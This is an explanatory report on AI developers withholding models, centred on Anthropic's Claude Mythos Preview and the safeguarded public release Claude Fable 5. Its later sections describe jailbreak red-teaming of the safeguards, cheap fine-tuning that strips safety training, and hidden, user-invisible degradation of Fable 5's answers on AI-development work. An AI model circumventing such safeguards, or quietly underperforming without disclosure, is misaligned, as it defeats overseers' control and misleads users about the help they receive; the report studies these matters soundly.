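# Developers' promises to withhold AI models from public release, and what happens when a safeguarded version follows

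## What does it mean to withhold an AI model?

An AI developer withholds a model when it builds the model but keeps it from the public. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. These announcements tend to be short, and developers use words such as "release", "available" and "deploy" in different senses. To understand what a developer has ruled out, a reader needs to know what a model is, how it can reach users, and how a promise differs from a plan.

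### Models, weights and products

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The trained weights are numbers stored in computer files. Anyone who has the files can run the model, copy it, and change it by training it further.

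Most people use what Bengio and colleagues call a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them, and never handle the weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

A developer can therefore make several products out of one model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A single product can also use more than one model. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers.

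### The steps from secrecy to openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model instead of the usual "open" or "closed", and later papers divide the scale slightly differently. Four levels are enough to interpret a developer's statement that it is withholding a model.

| Step | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer go back? |
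|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer, in its own work | The developer | Yes |
| Restricted access | Organisations or people the developer has selected or vetted | The developer and its hosting partners | Yes |
| General availability | Any customer who accepts the standard terms | The developer and its hosting partners | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Everyone who has downloaded them | No |

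A developer can stop at any step or skip one. It can also withhold a model from the public while using it heavily in its own research.

*California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of the largest models, defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company that serves a few dozen chosen partners has deployed its model in this sense, even if it has announced that the model is unreleased. Internal use is also excluded, but large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house.

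A developer that keeps a model's weights can quickly restrict access again after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

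Withdrawing a service ends access to the model but doesn't undo the effects of earlier access. Users keep the answers they have already received, including any software flaws the model found for them. Competitors may have used those answers for distillation, which is training another model to imitate the first.

Publishing the weights is different in kind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. This point is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes open models itself. A company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke accounts, update safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility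 Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the company has none of these controls over downloaded copies. A website that distributes models can delete its own copy, which will stop some casual users, but other copies survive elsewhere.

OpenAI (2024) described a case in which it and Microsoft found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI.

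A promise to withhold a model depends on the security of its files, because theft would put the model in others' hands without any decision by the developer. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Safeguards, and why public weights defeat them

Safeguards limit what users can get from a model. Developers train some of them into the weights, for instance by rewarding the model for refusing dangerous requests. Others work outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Account checks and later analysis of usage logs catch some of what the classifiers miss. No safeguard is reliable alone, and attackers regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the defences.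 A developer that hosts its model can still respond to new jailbreaks. After the June suspension, for example, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases.

These safeguards hold up poorly once the weights are public. The classifier runs on the developer's servers, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Refusal training is harder to avoid because it is part of the weights, but a little further training removes it. Toh and Jain cite one experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing, and another that needed about a hundred examples. Further training can weaken the safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm. An altered copy can then spread to many users, and safety tests on the original are a poor guide to how the copy will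 behave.

Running and retraining the largest models, however, takes substantial hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the danger at the frontier. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Filtering the data probably helps less where the dangerous skill and the useful skill are nearly the same, as with finding flaws in software.

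For a model of that sort, a safeguarded variant makes sense only as a hosted service. A safeguarded variant is a version of a withheld model, or of an equally capable one, released with added safeguards.

### Six questions to ask of a withholding statement

1. *What object does it cover?* It may be one set of weights, a product name or a level of capability. Weights are the narrowest object, because another round of training produces a different set. A name is not much broader, since the developer can choose a new one. A level of capability takes in successors and sister models, but then somebody has to decide which models reach it. "Mythos-class", Anthropic's label for models about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview or more so, is an object of this sort.

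2. *What act does it rule out?* "We will not publish the weights" leaves the developer free to sell access to everyone. "We will not make it generally available" leaves room for any number of selected customers. "Release" on its own could mean either step, and a careful reader should assume the weaker commitment until the developer says more.

3. *Is it a plan or a promise?* "We do not plan to" and "we will not" can describe the same conduct today and still leave the developer with very different freedom tomorrow.

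4. *What condition ends it?* OpenAI stated in 2024 that it would not deploy systems it rated "High" or "Critical" for risk unless its mitigations brought them down to "Medium" or below. The condition was explicit, and OpenAI did the rating. Who judges a condition can matter as much as what the condition is.

5. *How long does it last?* A statement may run to a date, until an event, or for ever. Many give no duration, and it would be a mistake to read silence as "for ever".

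6. *Who may change it?* Usually the developer, unless the statement gives someone else a say. California's act leaves this power in place for safety frameworks, the published policies on what a developer will do when a model reaches dangerous capabilities. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. It needs nobody's permission.

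### Plans, conditions and promises

The third question needs the most care because ordinary speech blurs the difference between stating a plan and making a promise. Pratt (2014) argued in *Some Features of Promises and Their Obligations* that a speaker promises only by communicating an intention to take on an obligation to the hearer. Someone who says "I'm not planning to sell the house" has stated only her current plans. If she sells it next year because she changed her mind, she has broken no promise. She misled the hearer only if she was already planning the sale when she spoke.

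Statements about withholding a model take three forms. A statement of intention reports present plans, which the developer can change without breaking a promise. A conditional commitment is a promise to withhold the model until, or unless, a stated condition is met. An indefinite promise has neither an end date nor a condition for release. Safety frameworks mostly aim for conditional commitments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as nested "if-then commitments", in which a dangerous test result triggers measures fixed in advance.

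A developer makes a conditional commitment when it promises not to release a model until a condition is met, as in "We will not release X until an outside tester has approved the safeguards." A statement such as "We hope to release X once our safeguards are ready" also mentions a condition, but it only describes a plan.

Some philosophers would draw the line less sharply than Pratt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes theories that trace the obligation to the expectations a speaker creates. Under these theories, a firmly worded plan might carry some obligation if the developer encouraged others to rely on it. That seems right, but it supports a duty to warn people of a change more strongly than a duty never to change the plan.

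A promise creates an obligation to the people it is made to, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that those people gain temporary authority over what the promisor does in the matter. A signed agreement names the partner who is owed the obligation, but when a company posts "we will not" on its website, it is hard to say who is owed it. Customers, governments and the general public are all candidates, and none of them has clearly been given the standing to complain or to release the company from its promise.

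### Two sentences compared

Suppose one company writes, "We do not plan to make model X generally available," and another writes, "We will never give anyone outside the company access to any model as capable as X." Newspapers might report both statements as "company refuses to release X".

| Question | "We do not plan to…" | "We will never…" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Model X, by name | Every model at X's level of capability |
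| Act | General availability | Any outside access |
| Plan or promise | Plan | Promise |
| Condition that ends it | None stated | None |
| Duration | As long as the plan lasts | For ever |
| Who may change it | The developer | Nobody named |

The first company can give X to a thousand selected customers the same day. It can release an equally capable sister model, Y, to everyone. It can also add safeguards to X and sell the result under another name. Whether that makes "model X" available depends on whether the name referred to the weights or the product. The company can even drop the plan next month and release X itself, which critics could fairly call a reversal but not a broken promise.

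The second company has given up nearly all of this. It cannot give selected partners access or offer a more capable successor, at least on the natural reading of "as capable as". It cannot even let outside safety testers or a government institute try the model, so outsiders would have to trust the company's account of it. The company can still use X internally. It could find software flaws or design drugs with X and sell the results, because selling what a model produces is different from giving access to the model.

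The second sentence still leaves unclear whether outsiders are using a model "as capable as X" if the company puts X behind classifiers that block its most dangerous skills. The classifiers make the service less capable without changing the model's weights. The stricter reading, that outsiders are using such a model, fits the wording better because the sentence refers to the model, but a company that wanted to leave no doubt would have to state which reading it meant.

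A company that promises "never" also has to keep that promise as other developers' models improve. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as capable as X from another developer within about a year, while the second company would still have to refuse its own customers access.

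## What did Anthropic say when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in several documents. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), introduced the model and a programme to give selected organisations access to it so they could find and repair flaws in important software. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reported the safety tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how the company's security researchers had tried the model on real software. In all three documents Anthropic stated, in slightly different words, that it was keeping the model from the public.

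### The wording

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it also said that it aimed to release equally capable models later. Both statements are in one sentence on the launch page, which begins "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available" and then gives the company's "eventual goal" as "to enable our users to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". Anthropic said it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk.

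Carlini and colleagues repeated the words "do not plan". They also described releasing the model "initially" to a limited group, and advised defenders to prepare for similar models to become generally available. In the system card, Anthropic reported a decision "not to make it generally available", and added that the findings would inform the release of future models and their safeguards. The decision sounds firmer than "do not plan", but by reporting it, Anthropic did not promise to stick to it.

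The launch page gives different answers to the six questions for the named model and for its class.

| Question | Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One model, by name | Any model about as capable, or more so |
| Act | General availability | Deployment "at scale" |
| Plan or promise | A plan not to do it | A goal of doing it |
| Condition | None stated | Progress on safeguards |
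| Duration | None stated | None stated ("eventual") |
| Who may change it | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic made promises elsewhere in the same documents. It was "committing" up to $100 million in usage credits, and it "will report publicly" on the project within 90 days. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish, by a set deadline, details of the flaws they had found, and to announce any change to their human review of bug reports before making it. Anthropic used no such language about withholding the model. This is fairly good evidence that it chose the words "do not plan" deliberately, and it makes the sentence a statement of intention.

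Anthropic's condition for releasing Mythos-class models is loose, with no threshold for "progress" and no named outside judge. Anthropic mentioned discussions with US officials and suggested that an independent body might one day take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but it gave neither the officials nor such a body a say over release.

The phrase "at scale" also left it somewhat unclear who would get these models. According to Nature's May feature *Too dangerous to release*, Anthropic did not respond when the journal asked whether it meant the public. But the company had already come close to answering nine days after the launch, when it restated the goal as "a broad release of Mythos-class models" in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. In its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it looked forward to "a general release" in the near future, once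 it had developed far stronger safeguards. Readers of these statements would have expected a public model of this class, and Claude Fable 5 arrived in June.

In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic paraphrased its earlier statement, writing that it had said it "would keep Claude Mythos Preview's release limited". This sounds more like a promise than the original did. The same sentence continues with the plan to test safeguards on weaker models first, so it most naturally means that limited access was the first step in a sequence. Still, a customer who saw only the paraphrase could reasonably have thought that Anthropic had promised more than it had.

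### A choice that the safety framework did not require

Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, which is the company's safety framework, Anthropic assessed whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whether it could dramatically speed up research, and whether it might act against its developer's intentions. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it believed the risk would remain low even if it made the model generally available.

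Anthropic cited cybersecurity, writing that its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was "largely due to" the model's skill with software flaws, which can be used to repair programs or attack them. It did not attribute the decision to the model's character. It called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, but warned that rare misbehaviour by such a capable system could do more damage.

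Since the framework had not imposed the restriction, no finding under the framework had to change before Anthropic could lift it.

### Who could use the model, and on what terms

Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners besides Anthropic were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

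The terms restricted partners to defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic used cybersecurity classifiers to monitor three kinds of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; those that sometimes are, such as developing an exploit; and those that usually are, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose not to have the classifiers block partners' requests, to avoid interrupting legitimate work. In models for general release, it planned to block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second.

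Although access was restricted, the model was also a commercial product. The usage credits covered much of the early cost. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Opus 4.7. They could reach the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon Web Services' page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, describes the model as a "gated research preview" and lists its end-of-service date as no earlier than 7 April 2027.

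Anthropic put an early version of the model into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before that, it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and also used it for model training and security. Technical staff who answered a survey estimated that they were roughly four times as productive as they would be without any AI, though Anthropic estimated that the effect on overall research progress was less than twofold.

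### The evidence of danger

An attacker must be able to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into an attack. Anthropic reported a large advance in both skills.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To find them, Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and let it read, run and debug the code by itself. They ran many copies in parallel, each focused on a different file, and then asked a final copy whether each reported bug was real and interesting.

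One of these runs uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen further findings. Another widely reported discovery was a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

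Carlini and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, had also found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, but was very poor at exploiting them. Claude Mythos Preview was better at this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the new model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities as one of Anthropic's "primary motivations" for avoiding a general release.

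| Anthropic's test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox 147 | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of fully patched open-source targets | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result counts successful attempts, and nearly all of them relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed, according to Anthropic's system card. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which a real attack would have to escape. When the researchers removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. In separate work, Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox.

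The takeover result comes from single runs on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the result of each run on a five-step scale of severity. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Opus 4.6 achieved one complete takeover, but Anthropic's researchers recorded only a crash at step three for that model.

Outside testers confirmed the advance and found some limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic reported in the system card that outside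 testers saw the model complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed a simulation of an operational technology environment, the kind of system that controls industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks lacked many ordinary defences, so the model's success there is better evidence that it can attack small, weakly protected companies than that it can attack banks or power grids.

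### How many flaws had been fixed by late May

The argument for restricting access is that if a model finds flaws faster than people can patch them, a public release lets attackers find the same flaws before they are patched. In April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%.

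*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted a lower figure that was circulating at the same time. Anthropic's public count, which covered flaws of every severity, listed 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or about 6%. The higher and lower figures both come from Anthropic, and both leave out flaws it had yet to report.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still inside the 90-day period it allows before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

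The May report also shows how accurately Mythos Preview rated the flaws it found. The model had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real. Only 1,094 were confirmed as high or critical, so the model had overrated more than a third of those reviewed. The April announcement had relied on a smaller, more flattering sample of 198 reports, in which contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws still holds up, since Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 in open-source code alone, even after allowing for the overrating, and its partners had found more than 10,000 in their own software.

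In both April and May, Anthropic tied the release of Mythos-class models to safeguards. It did not make patching a condition, although slow patching is a good argument for delay. It could therefore release such a model to the public while most of the known flaws remained unpatched, as long as it judged that the safeguards would stop users from exploiting them.

### "Too dangerous to release"

Many readers saw a shorter version of what Anthropic said. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company said the model was so skilled at exploiting software that "it's too dangerous to release". *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay published that month on Schneier on Security, attributed much the same judgement to Anthropic, as did Nature.

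"Too dangerous to release" is a fair paraphrase of part of Anthropic's position, but the phrase does not appear on the launch page. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and that this was "why we have yet to release Mythos-class models to the public". Without the "yet", the paraphrase sounds like a permanent fact about the model, and a reader would naturally conclude that the public would never get anything like it. Anthropic had described a gap between what the model could do and what its safeguards could stop at the time, and was working to close it. The phrase also blurs the difference between general availability and any release at all, when about 50 organisations already had access.

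The articles were often more accurate than the phrase "too dangerous to release". A caption in Nolan's article explains that Anthropic was restricting the release to give defenders more time. The Decoder used the phrase in its headline but reported the plan to make Mythos-class models broadly available after testing the safeguards on an Opus model. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the whole passage on the day of the launch and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

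### Was it marketing?

Willison also wrote, in a remark quoted by The Decoder, that a developer can easily "build buzz" for a new model by declaring it too dangerous for the public. Some AI researchers had dismissed OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt in 2019. There were reasons to be wary this time too, since Anthropic was selling access to the model whose power it was advertising, and most of the early evidence came from its own staff. Because over 99% of the flaws were unpatched, the company could not publish the details that would have let others check them. As Nature pointed out, researchers without access could not easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified.

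Willison himself thought the caution was probably warranted in this case. So that Anthropic's claims could be checked later, Carlini and colleagues also published cryptographic hashes of a number of unreleased findings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once a flaw is fixed and the document is public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the researchers had written that text by April. The hashes protect against findings invented afterwards, but they can't show that a flaw is as serious as its discoverers believe.

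Evidence from outside the company, including the British institute's tests, is a better reply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to see whether the model's abilities had been exaggerated, and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that the model seemed to be a "big deal". Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148.

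The Decoder also cites Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, who had noticed a sudden improvement in AI-written bug reports about a month earlier. His observation is weaker support for Anthropic's decision because it concerns AI tools in general. If anything, it suggests that publicly available tools already posed some of the danger.

This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the capability claims as hype. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, since the company could have both welcomed the publicity and been right to be cautious. It also doesn't show how much damage a general release in April would have done, because tests on undefended networks and known browser bugs give only a rough idea of what attackers would have achieved with the model.

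## How does the public version, Claude Fable 5, differ from the withheld model?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is a safeguarded version of a newer model, not of Mythos Preview, though the two models have roughly the same ability. In the launch system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of "a new large language model". They have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

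### Three models and two sets of weights

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 9 June | 9 June |
| Weights | Its own | Same as Fable 5 | Same as Mythos 5 |
| Access | Restricted | Restricted | General availability |
| Hacking requests | Classifiers monitor but don't block | Cyber safeguards lifted for vetted defenders | Classifiers block, and a weaker model answers |
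| Price per million tokens, in and out | $25 and $125 | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to the Project Glasswing partners as an upgrade and told them to expect a model comparable to Mythos Preview or a little stronger. Anthropic's own tests, which it ran with safeguards off, match that description. The last column below shows Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
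|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox 147 exploit | 70.8% | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, share of exploitation steps reached | 69% | 78% | 40% |
| Complete takeovers, from about 830 entry points into open-source software | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Known flaws reproduced in CyberGym | 83.1% | 83.8% | 78.1% |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

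Britain's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 and also found them similar to Mythos Preview. Each model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. But Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never did.

The public can therefore use weights that are about as good at hacking as the ones Anthropic withheld in April, and probably better at writing exploits. Only the safeguards prevent ordinary users from using those abilities.

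### A harmless request and a blocked one

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to rewrite a company's old billing software in a newer programming language. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic for signs of a cyberattack by monitoring the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. It finds no such signs here, so Fable 5 answers without the user noticing the check. The answer is as good as one from Mythos 5 because the two models share the same weights. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions in its early data ran like this from start to finish.

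If the same person then asks for a working exploit for a web browser flaw, this time the probe flags the conversation and passes it to a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cybersecurity exchanges. The system combines the two results and blocks Fable 5 from responding. The app then sends the request to Opus 4.8 and shows the user which model is answering. Opus 4.8 has its own, looser safeguards, so it may refuse or help as far as it can. The two-stage design presumably saves computation, since the larger second model only has to examine what the probe has flagged.

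When a request is blocked, software developers who connect to Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface by default get a refusal with a category for the reason, rather than an answer from another model. They can write their own code to try another model or switch on an automatic fallback.

When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. That seems right for finished exploits but somewhat less certain for the early steps of an attack, which Fable 5 may have time to carry out before the classifiers block the session.

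Opus 4.8, which receives the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands over, is not harmless. In tests, it reproduces known flaws nearly as often as the Mythos models do, and falls far behind only when it has to turn a flaw into an exploit. These results don't support the claim in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete those requests. CyberScoop more accurately describes the abilities left to Fable 5 users as impressive but not unique.

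### What else the safeguards cover

Fable 5 has new classifiers in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation. Requests that look like part of a distillation attempt go to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had been less worried about biology in April. By June it had stronger evidence of danger, partly from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams, which suggests that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for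 earlier models. At launch, Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, even harmless ones.

Anthropic also began keeping traffic from all its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can spread work over many conversations that each look harmless, and stored records may help the company spot the pattern. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data.

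By contrast, the two models differ little in their refusal training. On a standard set of harmful requests covering subjects such as violence and illegal drugs, Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%.

### Who tested the safeguards

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. It aimed for classifiers that would survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it did not expect the safeguards to be unbreakable. Its main worry was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

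The testers worked from realistic tasks such as building ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that any failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete one |
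| Gray Swan's public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Gray Swan's private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one bypass, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
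| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Uneven blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

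In its launch announcement, Anthropic emphasised that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, that estimate comes from the public competition, whose target was Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, protected by the same classifier and a slightly different probe. Anthropic also says that participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block.

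The least reassuring result came from the British institute, whose testers needed only hours to get answers to individual hacking questions. The unnamed partner got none, probably because it used jailbreaks already in circulation, which a developer can train against, while the institute developed its own. The institute cautioned against treating its time and effort as a measure of how robust the safeguards were, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

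Together, the tests are good evidence that Fable 5 would stop people who copy known jailbreaks, and that it was much harder to misuse than the models already on sale. They are weaker evidence that it would stop a skilled team with weeks to spend. In its announcement, Anthropic claimed only that remaining jailbreaks should be slow and costly enough for the company to catch them before anyone used them widely.

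### The cost in harmless requests

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. It calls these requests a safety margin. A request to debug networking code is almost certainly fine, but a classifier that blocks some requests like it is less likely to miss a dangerous one. Anthropic says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

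The company said the classifiers fired in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it isn't an error rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology, and people in those fields had a very different experience. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These are defensive tasks, so if his experience was typical, the classifiers were responding to the subject of cybersecurity more than to signs of harm.

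The writer Zvi Mowshowitz could not ask Fable 5 about its own system card, presumably because the card discusses hacking and weapons. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he nevertheless defended the safeguards. He argued that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos 5, so Fable 5 should be compared with everyone using Opus all the time. By that comparison, he argued, being sent back to Opus in 5% of sessions is a small loss.

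This argument is strong for the average user but weaker for a security analyst or a biologist, because in their own fields the release added little to what Opus 4.8 already provided.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5's safeguards for AI development were initially hidden from users. In the first version of the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic wrote that they "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer requests about work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but less well than it could.

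Anthropic named three possible methods. It could alter the prompt before the model processed it, use "steering vectors" to shift the network's activations in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training. If it used extra training, Fable 5 handled these requests with slightly different weights from those of Mythos 5.

The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it was worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that classifiers would restrain the people most willing to ignore the ban.

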